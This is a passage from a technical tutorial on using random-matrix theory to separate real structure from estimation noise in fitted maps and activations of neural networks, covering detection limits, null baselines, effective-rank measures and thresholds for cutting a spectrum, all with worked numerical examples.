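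A whitened map is a rectangular noise matrix with a true map added to it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, solved this case. For a square matrix the result is simple if we measure strength in noise units, dividing each singular value by σ√p, which puts the bulk edge at 2. A true direction of strength x leaves no separate singular value if x is 1 or less. If x is greater than 1, it appears at

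x + 1/x

and the squared overlap between each estimated singular vector and the true one is

1 − 1/x²

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

In the common example, one noise unit is 31.6, so the detection limit is a whitened strength of 31.6, or a true singular value of 0.316. The table shows the formulas' results for single directions of various strengths.

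| True singular value | Whitened strength | Appears at | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | inside the bulk | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | inside the bulk | 0 |
| 0.35 | 35 | 63.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 200 | 205 | 0.975 |

The limit is lower than the edge because the singular value decomposition picks out the direction with the largest stretch, which can be tilted away from the true direction. Suppose the true direction has a whitened strength of 50. Noise adds a random vector of length about 31.6 to the output of any fixed input direction, so the fitted map stretches the true input direction by √(50² + 31.6²), or about 59. That is less than the 63 that noise alone can reach, but tilting towards noise that happens to add to the true direction raises the stretch to 70. The tilt makes the direction detectable but the estimate of it less accurate.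 Below the limit, no tilt gives a larger stretch than noise alone can produce.

A singular value just above the edge can therefore be real while its direction is mostly wrong. At a true singular value of 0.35, 82% of the estimated direction's squared length is noise. A researcher who tried to name that direction from the texts that activate it most would mainly be reading noise. (Gavish and Donoho recommend cutting a spectrum somewhat above the edge for this reason.)

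The concentrated map has ten equal singular values, so the estimate has ten values near 110, scattered by a few units, and the other 990 lie below them in the bulk. The overlap of 0.90 applies to the ten directions as a group, meaning that each estimated direction has about 90% of its squared length in the space that the ten true directions span. The ten true directions can't be told apart because their singular values are equal.

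The diffuse map produces no outliers because each of its directions has a whitened strength of only about 10. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to a thousand true directions, since it assumes that their number stays fixed as the matrix grows. Gavish and Donoho found that their predictions became inaccurate with only four true directions in a 50 by 50 matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi refer to other theory for the case where the true map has a continuous spectrum and changes the shape of the entire bulk. The diffuse map moves the bulk edge from 63 to about 66. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1 would move it just as far, so the shift is evidence of structure only if the noise level is known accurately from another source.

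When the inputs and outputs have different dimensions, d and p, and the inputs are isotropic, the detection limit for a true singular value is σ(dp)^(1/4)/√n. Quadrupling the number of pairs, n, halves this limit. If the inputs have standard deviation s along a direction, the limit for that direction is divided by s, so the map is hardest to detect along directions in which the input activations vary least.

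The input and output directions also differ in accuracy when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ. With 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and a true singular value of 0.316, the squared overlap is 0.82 for the output direction but only 0.45 for the input direction. The input direction is usually the one researchers want to interpret.

### What breaks the formula

The formula assumes that the entries of the whitened noise are independent and have the same variance. Activations can violate this assumption in several ways, most of which create false outliers.

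Noise that is correlated across outputs can produce singular values as large as real ones. If the noise in every pair of outputs has a correlation of 0.01, its variance is about 11 in the direction where all the outputs rise together. By the formula of Baik and colleagues, this produces a singular value near 110, where the concentrated map's real ones appear. A correlation above about 0.001 is enough to push one noise singular value out of the bulk. Unequal noise has a similar effect. If ten of the thousand outputs have noise ten times as strong as the others, noise alone produces ten singular values of roughly 300.

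Whitening the outputs as well removes these outliers, but it requires estimating the noise covariance from the residuals. In the common example, errors in that estimate raise the bulk edge from 63 to about 71.

Economists have long used a version of this double whitening. *Large dimension forecasting models and random singular value spectra* separately transforms the inputs and the outputs into uncorrelated variables of unit variance, then takes the singular values of the correlations between the two sets. Each singular value is itself a correlation, so it lies between 0 and 1. Noise alone can make these values high. For 10,000 pairs of unrelated 1,000-dimensional vectors, the largest is about 0.6. *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) warns against a simpler baseline without whitening, because it mixes correlations within each set with those between the sets. In the application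 it describes, only one or perhaps two singular values emerge from the noise band.

The formula also doesn't hold for the fitted map before whitening. Even with isotropic inputs, a sample of 10,000 varies slightly more in some directions than in others, so the raw map's noise singular values reach about 0.70 instead of the 0.63 the formula gives.

The discrepancy grows if the inputs truly have unequal variance. Suppose half of the thousand input directions have variance 1 and the other half 0.01. The singular values of the raw noise then reach about 5.9, but the formula puts the edge at 4.7 using the average size of the errors, so dozens of noise directions would be mistaken for signal.

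Random-matrix theory can still be useful for real networks when input variances are unequal. Wei and colleagues used it to justify a classical estimate of test error, and tested that estimate on regressions from image networks' representations, whose variances are very unequal. The estimate used only the training data, yet it was accurate over a wide range of dataset sizes and ridge penalties, for both trained and untrained networks. This supports the theory's predictions of overall error, though it does not directly test the bulk edge for a fitted map.

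**Dependent tokens.** The earlier example had 10,000 pairs from 100 texts, with a correlation of 0.2 between inputs from the same text and 0.25 between their errors. The 100 tokens in each text therefore share part of their error. For Gaussian data, the whitened noise has about a hundred large singular values, one per text, running from roughly 90 to 190. The concentrated map's ten values near 110 would be hard to distinguish from them. The remaining noise values would form an ordinary-looking bulk below, so a researcher might well conclude that the map has about a hundred real directions.

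**Heavy tails.** One unusual token can also produce an outlier. If one of the 10,000 pairs has errors ten times the normal size in every output, it adds a direction of strength about 100 to the whitened map, which again appears as a singular value near 110. Milder departures from Gaussian noise have little effect. Gavish and Donoho's predictions of error also held in small simulations with uniform noise, random signs, and moderately heavy tails (Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom).

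Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem also covers noise with other spectra. From the noise spectrum, it gives the detection limit and the positions of the outliers, provided the true directions have no special alignment with the noise. For example, if the noise were a random rotation, whose singular values are all 1, the limit would be zero, so every true direction would produce an outlier, however weak it was. The researcher still has to find the noise spectrum, usually by generating examples of noise.

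### Shuffled pairs

The simplest empirical baseline shuffles the outputs across inputs and refits the map. Shuffling preserves the variances and correlations within the inputs and within the outputs, but breaks the link between the two. This baseline tests the hypothesis that the inputs and outputs have no relation at all.

This idea comes from parallel analysis, a method for counting the important components of a single table of data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the procedure, which shuffles each column separately, 19 times by default, and compares the real table's largest singular value with the largest from each shuffled table. If the real value is larger than all 19, the procedure counts one component and moves on to the second largest value, stopping at the first failure. If the real table is pure noise, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest singular value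 among the 20 tables, so the default gives a 5% false alarm rate at the first step.

The permutation method worked in practice for decades before anyone proved why. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that it reliably selects large components in certain high-dimensional models, because shuffling destroys the low-rank signal and leaves the noise unchanged. The paper also proves that the method misses smaller components, an effect called shadowing. A strong component adds to the variance of the columns, and shuffling turns this extra variance into noise.

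Shadowing can be serious for a fitted map. Suppose the true map has ten singular values of 10, which together explain half of the output variance, and an eleventh of 0.7. The eleventh appears at about 84 in the whitened fit, well above the true noise edge of 63. Shuffling each output separately doubles the noise variance, because the signal now counts as noise. This raises the baseline's edge to about 89, so the comparison misses the eleventh direction.

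Shuffling whole output vectors instead keeps the ten strong output directions together, so the shuffled fit has ten noise values near 320. A researcher who compares every real singular value with the largest shuffled one will miss a true direction with a value as high as 3, but would find it by comparing the eleventh real value with the eleventh shuffled value.

A real map usually has a strong part that nobody doubts and a weak part whose rank is in dispute, so shadowing is likely to matter for the weak part. Statisticians have proposed removing each strong component before testing the next. But according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), even improved versions of parallel analysis remain sensitive to large signals.

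The shuffling also has to match the dependence in the data. Shuffling individual tokens across the dataset breaks up texts, so the baseline lacks the large noise singular values that texts produce. Swapping the outputs of whole texts of equal length keeps those values. Shuffling tokens within each text leaves inputs and outputs matched in topic and author, so that baseline tests whether the map carries information about individual tokens beyond what the text as a whole provides.

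### Simulated noise

A second baseline starts from the residuals, the differences between the outputs and the fitted map's predictions. The researcher estimates their covariance, generates Gaussian noise with the same covariance independently for each input-output pair, and fits a map from the real inputs to this noise. This baseline tests the hypothesis that the outputs are only noise of this kind.

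Because the residuals exclude whatever the map predicts, strong true directions do not inflate the baseline. The method can also test a more useful hypothesis than noise alone. A researcher can keep the ten strongest directions of the fitted map, add simulated noise to their predictions, and refit. If the eleventh singular value of the real fit is much larger than the eleventh in the simulations, ten directions plus noise of this kind do not explain the data.

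A fit with 1,000 inputs absorbs a tenth of the noise in 10,000 pairs, so the residuals have only 90% of the true noise variance. Dividing their summed squares by 9,000 instead of 10,000 corrects the estimate of the residual covariance. Without this correction, the simulated edge would be 60 instead of 63, and about 14 directions of pure noise would lie above it. The simulation should also repeat every step of the original analysis, including any whitening of the outputs, so that the baseline includes the errors those steps add.

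Simulated Gaussian noise reproduces correlations between outputs but not heavy tails or dependence between tokens. Reusing the real residuals captures both better. For example, multiplying all the residuals from a text by the same random sign before refitting preserves the dependence within that text and the size of unusual errors.

An averaged Jacobian has no residuals, but we can estimate its noise in a similar way. We can average over each half of the prompts separately, subtract one average from the other, and divide by two. The common part cancels, and what remains has, on average, the same squared size as the estimation error in the full average.

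### Shuffled baselines that keep part of the signal

A randomised baseline may keep some of the structure it was meant to remove. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this in *SteerCheck* for steering vectors in the language model Qwen3-14B. Their vector, meant to make the model less sycophantic, was the average of 128 activation differences, each between a pair of contrasting examples. They compared it with three kinds of random vector. The first pointed in a uniformly random direction, and the second in a random direction within the span of the activations' eight strongest principal components. For the third, they reversed each of the 128 differences with probability one half before averaging, which should remove any consistent contrast. They scaled all the vectors to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

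Uniformly random directions had almost no alignment with the real vector (the standard deviation of their cosines with it was 0.014). The sign-reversed vectors' cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, and 25.3% of the 320 vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Four of them, all with cosines above 0.80, changed the model's behaviour more than the real vector did. The real vector therefore passed the test against uniformly random directions but failed the one against sign-reversed vectors.

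The cause is that the individual differences vary most along the direction of their own average. Random signs make the component along this direction average out to zero over many randomisations, but in any single randomisation it is usually not zero. Its typical size is the root-mean-square component of a single difference along the average direction, divided by √n. The length of the whole randomised vector is typically the root-mean-square length of a single difference, also divided by √n. The √n cancels in the cosine, so the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

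A = (root-mean-square component along the average) / (root-mean-square length)

More pairs therefore don't necessarily help. For the Qwen3-14B vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921. Luo and colleagues stress that the randomisation test can still be valid, since that depends on whether the two members of each pair are interchangeable under the hypothesis. But the baseline includes vectors close to the real one, so failing to beat it is weak evidence that the real direction has no special effect. All 21 combinations come from related Qwen models, and the measurements of behaviour cover one layer of one model.

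Reversing the signs of whole rows is useless for questions about rank, because it multiplies the table of differences by a diagonal matrix of ones and minus ones, which leaves every singular value unchanged. Even a table with a single strong direction would have the same spectrum after this randomization.

Shuffled input–output pairs can similarly retain part of the real map. If the activations have large averages and the researcher fits without an intercept, every shuffled map still sends the average input roughly to the average output. Subtracting the averages first prevents this. Reporting how strongly the randomised results align with the real one is a general check, which Luo and colleagues recommend for steering vectors.

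### Untrained networks

The third common baseline is to run the same analysis on an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. This tests whether the result depends on training, not whether it is estimation noise. An untrained network still computes definite functions of its input, so its layers are related to one another, and a map fitted between them contains both real structure and estimation error.

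*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a random-network baseline can greatly exaggerate the effect of training if its ridge penalty isn't tuned. A linear probe is a linear map from a network's activations to some known property of the input. The team generated 10,000 drawings in each of two visual styles, each with four people and two animals in known positions, and fitted probes from the activations of DINOv3, a trained image model, to the 12 position coordinates. The probes explained 88% of the variance in position. With random weights they explained 33%, but this rose to 66% when the team tuned the ridge penalty by cross-validation. The fixed penalty had lowered the random network's score more because its activations varied less.

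Most of what the probes could do therefore did not require training. In a small simulation, the difference between trained and untrained networks disappeared. A linear probe could decode two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from random networks with about 100 or more units, because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate almost any smooth function. A probe's success on an untrained network is real and would hold up on new data, so no test for estimation noise would reject it.

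Fitting in the reverse direction separated trained from random networks more clearly. The positions predicted 18% of the variance in the trained model's activations but only 2% in the random model's. The predicted part of the activations was also more concentrated in the trained model, where the top 17 principal components covered 90% of it, compared with 55 to 59 in random versions.

Untrained networks do not always give the more spread-out spectrum. On three standard collections of synthetic images, the same study measured the participation ratio of activations, an effective rank that counts roughly how many directions carry most of the variance. It was at most 3.8 for random networks, against 8.7 to 16.6 for trained models. Wei and colleagues likewise found that variance falls off more slowly from direction to direction in the representations of trained image networks than in those of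 untrained ones. Training helped because the strong directions matched the task better.

If a trained map has a higher rank than its untrained counterpart, the difference may come from something training added, or only from the untrained network's low-dimensional activations. Both maps also contain estimation error, and its size depends on each network's noise and input variance, so a fair comparison of their ranks requires a separate noise baseline for each.

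## What do the measures of effective rank count, and how do small samples distort them?

Researchers cannot use strict rank to distinguish a fitted map from noise, so they use counts that give weak directions less weight. These counts can differ more than tenfold on the same matrix. Noise and small samples also distort them in different ways.

### The common measures

A matrix with singular values 10, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 0.01 has a strict rank of 6. The numerical rank ignores singular values below a chosen tolerance, so it is 5 with a tolerance of 1% of the largest value and 6 with a tolerance of 0.05%. Software usually sets the tolerance near the size of rounding errors, which are far smaller than the noise in a fitted map, so the default numerical rank of a fitted map normally equals its strict rank.

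Most other measures start from the squared singular values, which here are 100, 16, 4, 4, 1 and 0.0001 and sum to about 125. One common measure is the smallest number of components that account for at least 90% of this total. The first two account for 92.8%, so the effective rank is 2. With a 95% threshold, it is 3.

The stable rank divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, giving 125/100 = 1.25. The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the squares by the sum of their squares:

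(100 + 16 + 4 + 4 + 1)² / (100² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 1²) = 15,625 / 10,289 = 1.52

The entropy effective rank comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), who wanted a smooth substitute for rank that an optimisation algorithm could minimise. They divide each singular value, without squaring it, by the sum of all of them. This gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, and the effective rank is

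exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum inside the brackets, including its minus sign, is the entropy, which is largest when all the shares are equal. The exponential converts the entropy into a number of directions. In the example, the shares are about 0.526, 0.210, 0.105, 0.105, 0.053 and 0.0005, and the result is 3.66. Other researchers apply the formula to squared singular values, which gives 2.01 for the same example.

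| Measure | Value for the example |
|---|---|
| Strict rank | 6 |
| Numerical rank, 1% tolerance | 5 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular values | 3.66 |
| Components for 95% of squared size | 3 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values | 2.01 |
| Components for 90% of squared size | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 |

If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, the stable rank, the participation ratio and both entropy counts all equal k. They differ only when the non-zero values are unequal.

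Several of these measures belong to one family, as Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains. Let pᵢ now be the share of the total squared size in direction i. The family is

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

where a larger q gives more weight to the strong directions. Setting q to 0 gives the strict rank, and q = 2 gives the participation ratio. As q approaches 1 the formula approaches the entropy count on squared values, and as q grows without limit it approaches the stable rank. The count never rises as q increases, so the stable rank is never above the participation ratio, which is never above the entropy count. The participation ratio also cannot exceed the square of the stable rank.

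Del Giudice recommends the entropy count for general use and considers the stable rank too insensitive, because it ignores how the squared size is divided among the directions after the first. For example, squared values of 2 and 2 give the same stable rank, 2, as squared values of 2, 1 and 1.

Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, and *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that "numerical rank" is another name for the stable rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) attributes the entropy count to Roy and Vetterli but defines it on eigenvalues.

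A single paper can use two formulas under one name. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) studied a least-squares map that predicts the next state of a simple environment. They compute the map's participation ratio from singular values in the main text, but their appendix defines it for weight matrices with squared singular values. On the six-value example, the first version gives 2.89 and the second 1.52. Their conclusion does not depend on the choice, because they compared four measures and all of them fell as the model had to predict further ahead. Comparing absolute values from different papers is less safe.

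### Different counts for one language model

The measures can disagree much more in a real network. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, trained a language model with one layer that it reuses at every token. The model keeps its working state in a single vector of 2,496 numbers. Wang collected 16,000 of these vectors and measured how their variance divides among perpendicular directions. The stable rank was 40 and the participation ratio was 398. It took 1,131 directions to reach 90% of the variance and 2,099 to reach 99%.

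The same state therefore uses between 1.6% and 84% of its width, depending on the measure. A stable rank of 40 means that the strongest direction holds 1/40 of the variance, or 2.5%. The 1,131 directions reflect a long tail of hundreds of directions that each hold much less than that. The figures fit Wang's conclusion that the content of the state is not confined to a small subspace. But someone who reported only the stable rank could have described the state as roughly 40-dimensional.

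These figures also depend on centring, which means subtracting the average vector first. The average vector has a length of about 107, and a typical state about 132. Without centring, the direction of the average would hold at least 107²/132², or 66%, of the total squared length. The stable rank would then be about 1.5 and the participation ratio about 2.3, so Wang's 40 and 398 are possible only for centred states. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' answers are, also reports lower values without centring because the average direction dominates the spectrum.

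### What noise does to each measure

Estimation error alone can produce a stable rank of about 250 in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of independent noise with variance 1, like the whitened noise in the common example. Each of the matrix's million squared entries averages 1, so the squared singular values sum to about 1,000,000. The largest singular value is near the bulk edge of 63.2, and its square is about 4,000. Dividing the sum by this square gives the stable rank, 1,000,000/4,000 = 250.

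The participation ratio also requires the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. If E is the noise matrix, this equals the sum of the squared entries of EᵀE. The thousand diagonal entries of EᵀE are each about 1,000, so their squares add up to about a billion. Each of the roughly one million entries off the diagonal is a sum of 1,000 products that average zero, so its square averages 1,000. These add another billion. The participation ratio is therefore

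(10⁶)² / (2 × 10⁹) = 500

By the same arguments, a d by p noise matrix has a participation ratio of dp/(d + p) and a stable rank of dp/(√d + √p)². With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, these are about 91 and 58.

The concentrated map has ten singular values of 1, so its true stable rank and participation ratio are both 10. After whitening, the ten values become 100. They add 100,000 to the sum of squares, making 1,100,000, and produce ten singular values near 110 in the fit. The stable rank is then about 1,100,000/110² = 91, or slightly lower in a real sample, where the largest of the ten values would be a little above 110. The ten large values contribute about 1.46 billion to the sum of fourth powers and the remaining 990 about 1.94 billion, so the participation ratio is 1.21 × 10¹² / (3.40 × 10⁹), or 356.

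The other entries in this table come from the same kind of calculation, using the quarter-circle shape of the noise spectrum.

| Measure | Noise alone | Concentrated map, true | Concentrated map, fitted | Diffuse map, true | Diffuse map, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 250 | 10 | 91 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Participation ratio | 500 | 10 | 356 | 1,000 | 502 |
| Components for 90% | 510 | 9 | 496 | 900 | 510 |
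| Entropy effective rank (singular values) | 805 | 10 | 791 | 1,000 | 806 |

Noise pulls every measure towards the value it would have for noise alone. It greatly raises the effective rank of the concentrated map but lowers that of the diffuse map. A participation ratio of 500 therefore doesn't establish that a map uses 500 directions, and the map could use all 1,000.

The stable rank separates the concentrated map from noise best, giving 91 for the map and 250 for noise. The entropy count hardly separates them because it gives so much weight to weak directions, which are nearly all noise here. Del Giudice prefers the entropy count, which suits the tutorial's stated purpose of describing all the variation in a dataset, including noise. But it is a poor choice for finding a few real directions in a noisy map.

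### Removing the contribution of noise

If the noise is well understood, a researcher can subtract its contribution. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, derive the correction for a d by p matrix with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Let S₂ be the sum of the squared singular values of the noisy matrix and S₄ the sum of their fourth powers. Then

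U₁ = S₂ − dp

U₂ = S₄ − 2(d + p + 1)S₂ + dp(d + p + 1)

On average, U₁ and U₂ equal the sums of second and fourth powers for the true matrix, so U₁²/U₂ estimates its participation ratio.

For the concentrated map, U₁ is about 100,000 and U₂ is about a billion, so the corrected participation ratio is 10. For the diffuse map, U₂ is only about 11 million, and the corrected ratio is about 909. This is the correct value for the whitened map, and it is below 1,000 because the 10,000 sampled inputs vary slightly more in some directions than in others. The estimate's random error is a few per cent for the concentrated map and roughly 20% for the diffuse one.

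The correction can therefore distinguish the two maps even though every direction of the diffuse map is below the detection limit. It can estimate how widely the signal is spread across directions, but it can't identify which directions are real.

This works only if the researcher knows the noise very well, because the diffuse map contributes less than 0.5% of S₄ and noise accounts for nearly all the rest. If the assumed noise variance is wrong by 1%, the estimate for the diffuse map moves to about 800 or 1,130. If it is 5% too high, U₂ becomes negative and the estimate is meaningless. In the common example, the residuals determine the variance to within about 0.05%, which is easily accurate enough. With real activations, correlated outputs and dependent tokens could cause much larger errors, because the formulas assume that noise is independent across entries.

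The stable rank is harder to correct. Thépaut and Verzelen estimate it for a square matrix as U₁/(σ₁² − p), where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the noisy matrix. This gives 9 for the concentrated map, where the true value is 10, but about 30 for the diffuse map, where the true value is 1,000. They show that the estimate is reliable only if the largest true singular value is well above (dp)^(1/4). In the common example, that threshold is 31.6, the same as the detection limit, and the diffuse map's whitened singular values are only about 10.

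Thépaut and Verzelen recommend measures built from even powers of the singular values, such as the participation ratio. They prove that no unbiased estimator exists for the plain sum of singular values, which is part of Roy and Vetterli's formula. This is a practical reason to prefer the participation ratio for noisy maps.

### Small samples of activations

Unlike the effective rank of a map, the effective rank of activations usually comes out too low in small samples. A sample of 50 activations can span at most 50 directions, however many the network uses. Del Giudice explains that small samples also distort the eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal directions. The large ones come out too large and the small ones too small, so the variance looks concentrated in fewer directions than it really is.

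The size of the bias is easy to derive for the participation ratio. Suppose all activations have length 1 and their mean is zero. The true participation ratio γ of their covariance matrix is then 1 divided by the average squared dot product of two independently drawn activations, so that average is 1/γ. The usual calculation on a sample of P activations averages over all P² pairs, including the P pairs that match an activation with itself. Those pairs have a dot product of 1 whatever γ is, so they add about 1/P to the average.

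A similar term appears if the researcher records only Q coordinates out of a much larger number, as neuroscientists do when they record a few hundred neurons from a brain region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, combine the two effects into a scaling law:

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

They derive it for large P, Q and γ, assuming that all inputs evoke responses of similar overall size and that all neurons respond about equally strongly. With 200 inputs, 100 neurons and a true participation ratio of 50, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, so the measured value is about 29. With 100 neurons, it could not rise above about 33 however many inputs were used.

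The law also explains the measured dimensionality of 500 for pure noise. Independent noise has unlimited true dimensionality, so 1/γ is zero. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, that leaves 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 1/500, which is the reciprocal of the measured value.

For language models there is usually no 1/Q term, because researchers can record every coordinate. Suppose an activation has a true participation ratio of 100. A sample of 48 sentences would give an estimate of about 32, and a sample of 483 would give about 83. Someone comparing two datasets of these sizes might conclude that the larger one evokes a much richer representation, even though they differ only in the number of sentences.

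Equal sample sizes make comparisons fairer but shrink the differences. With 48 sentences each, true values of 100 and 400 would appear as about 32 and 43. Wang's sample is large enough that this bias is minor. If the 16,000 vectors were independent, the law would correct 398 to only about 408. Dependence between neighbouring tokens would make the correction somewhat larger, but it could hardly explain the gap between 40 and 1,131.

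### Averaging over unequal indices

The participation ratio is a ratio of two averages of products of four activation values, taken over pairs of inputs and pairs of neurons. Chun and colleagues reduce its bias by averaging only over terms in which the inputs are all different and the neurons are all different. With independent sampling, the numerator and the denominator are then each correct on average. Subtracting the sample mean brings more inputs into each term, so the method needs at least four inputs. The ratio still has a small bias, which they find negligible unless the sample is very small.

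Chun and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sizes, while the uncorrected one was well below 50. They also added noise with a variance of 0.2, but the signal in each entry had a variance of 50, so this barely tested robustness to noise.

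They then took random subsets of four sets of brain recordings made while the subjects viewed natural images. The recordings came from mouse visual cortex, two macaque visual areas, and human visual cortex, and were made with three technologies. In every case the corrected estimate changed least as they varied the number of images or neurons. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these brain regions, so this shows only that the estimate is consistent across sample sizes, which is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient.

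The language model test used 4,096-dimensional activations from Llama 3 at the last token of 483 sentences, in each of nine languages. Correcting only for the sampling of sentences worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for the sampling of neurons did no better than the uncorrected estimate. The law predicts this when the researcher can observe every neuron.

With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate of dimensionality was far too low at every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards, but the corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers. An uncorrected profile may therefore be enough to find the layer with the highest dimensionality, but not to measure that dimensionality.

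Brain recordings are also noisy, and noise raises the participation ratio. To correct for this, Chun and colleagues present the same inputs twice and multiply values from the first trial by values from the second. If a neuron's true response is a and the noise in the two trials is e₁ and e₂, the product (a + e₁)(a + e₂) averages to a², because the noise terms are independent and average to zero. Squaring the response from a single trial would give, on average, a² plus the noise variance. In a simulation of a curved surface with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3, a version of their estimator for small neighbourhoods recovered the true dimensionality, while a popular method based on nearest neighbours greatly overestimated it.

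The method does not remove noise that persists from one trial to the next, such as slow drift in the recording. Noise shared between neurons within a trial can also remain, because the denominator multiplies the responses of two neurons in the same trial.

Repeating a prompt to a transformer would produce the same activations, so the equivalent of two trials is to fit the map twice, on separate sets of texts. The two fits have the same true map but independent errors. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products therefore estimates the squared size of the true map without requiring the noise variance.

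### Reporting an effective rank

A paper that reports an effective rank should give the formula, including whether it uses singular values or their squares, and describe any subtraction or rescaling done first. The word "centred" is not always specific enough, because Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each neuron's average over inputs from subtracting each input's average over neurons, and the two generally give different participation ratios. They recommend the first for questions about how a network represents a set of inputs. For tables of activation differences, centring can remove the effect under study.

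The number of samples also matters and, when the samples are tokens, so does the number of separate texts. A simple check is to recompute the measure on half the data. If the participation ratio of a set of activations is substantially higher on the full sample than on half of it, the full-sample value is probably still too low. For a whitened map fitted to data, a fall in the participation ratio as the data increase suggests that noise had inflated it.

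Finally, readers need the same measure for a null baseline with the same shape and processing, as in Altaf's comparison of a weight update with random initialisations. For the concentrated map, a useful report would give the participation ratio (356), the value for simulated noise (500), the number of independent pairs (10,000), and the method, which uses squared singular values after whitening. The gap of 144 is evidence that the map contains some concentrated structure, but it is not an estimate of the map's rank, which is 10.

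## Where should the spectrum be cut?

The participation ratio can show that a fitted map has some concentrated structure, but not which directions to keep. To select them, a researcher has to choose a cut and set every singular value below it to zero. In the fit of the concentrated map, ten singular values are near 110 and the noise bulk ends near 63, so any cut between the two keeps the right ten directions. For a weaker direction with a singular value of 66 or 70, the usual rules give different answers.

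### Elbows and percentages

The most popular method is to plot the singular values in order and cut at the elbow, where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope. Raymond Cattell proposed this "scree test" in 1966, and his paper still gets more than 1,000 citations a year, according to Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020) in *ScreeNOT*. The method has some basis. Gavish and Donoho explain that when the data are a low-rank matrix plus noise, the elbow lies at the bulk edge. But Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, warn that scree plots can be quite unreliable. The plot slopes even when all the true variances are equal, so a reader can easily see an elbow in pure noise.

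Another common practice is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed percentage of the fitted map's squared size. At 90%, this keeps 496 directions of the fitted concentrated map, of which 486 are noise. The ten real directions hold only 11% of the fit's squared size, so any higher percentage includes noise. With 100,000 pairs instead of 10,000, they would hold 51%. The right percentage therefore depends on the amount of data and can't be fixed in advance.

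Owen and Perry also mention the Kaiser–Guttman rule, which keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above average. In a square matrix of pure noise, about 39% of the squared singular values are above average, so the rule would keep about 390 directions in the whitened noise of the common example.

### The Gavish–Donoho threshold

Gavish and Donoho assume that the observed matrix is a true matrix of low rank plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in every entry. They look for the cut that brings the truncated matrix as close as possible to the true one in total squared error. For a large p by p matrix, the best cut is

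(4/√3) σ√p ≈ 2.309 σ√p

In the common example this is about 73, well above the bulk edge of 63.

The cut is higher than the edge because a direction can be real and still make the estimate worse. Suppose a true direction has strength x in noise units (multiples of σ√p). Dropping it causes a squared error of x². Keeping it adds a term of size y that points partly the wrong way, and the error is

y² + x² − 2xyc

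where c is the cosine between the true and estimated input directions times the same cosine for the outputs. For a square matrix above the detection limit, y is x + 1/x and c is 1 − 1/x², so the error of keeping the direction simplifies to 2 + 3/x². This equals x² when x is √3. A direction of that strength appears at √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, which is the threshold.

The table applies this calculation to single directions in the common example, with errors in the squared units of the whitened map.

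| True singular value | Appears at | Error if dropped | Error if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 63.6 | 1,225 | 4,449 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 2,500 | 3,200 |
| 0.55 | 73 | 3,025 | 2,992 |
| 1 | 110 | 10,000 | 2,300 |

A true singular value must therefore exceed about 0.55 to be worth keeping, although anything above 0.316 is detectable in principle. The rule discards a singular value of 70 even though it is almost certainly not noise. The number of directions above the cut is thus the number that improve the estimate, which can be smaller than the number that are demonstrably real.

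For a matrix with dimensions d and p, where d is the smaller, let β = d/p. The cut is then σ√p times

√( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) )

With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this gives a cut of 50, compared with a bulk edge of 42. The cut is 15% to 20% above the edge for most matrix shapes and about 40% above it for very elongated ones.

If the noise level is unknown, the median singular value can stand in for it. In a square noise matrix the median is about 0.808 σ√p, and dividing 2.309 by 0.808 gives the rule

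cut = 2.858 × median singular value

The median singular value of the whitened noise in the common example is about 25.5, which again gives a cut of 73. Ten strong directions among a thousand barely move the median, so the rule works almost as well as if the researcher knew σ. For matrices of other shapes, Gavish and Donoho approximate the multiplier by 0.56β³ − 0.95β² + 1.82β + 1.43.

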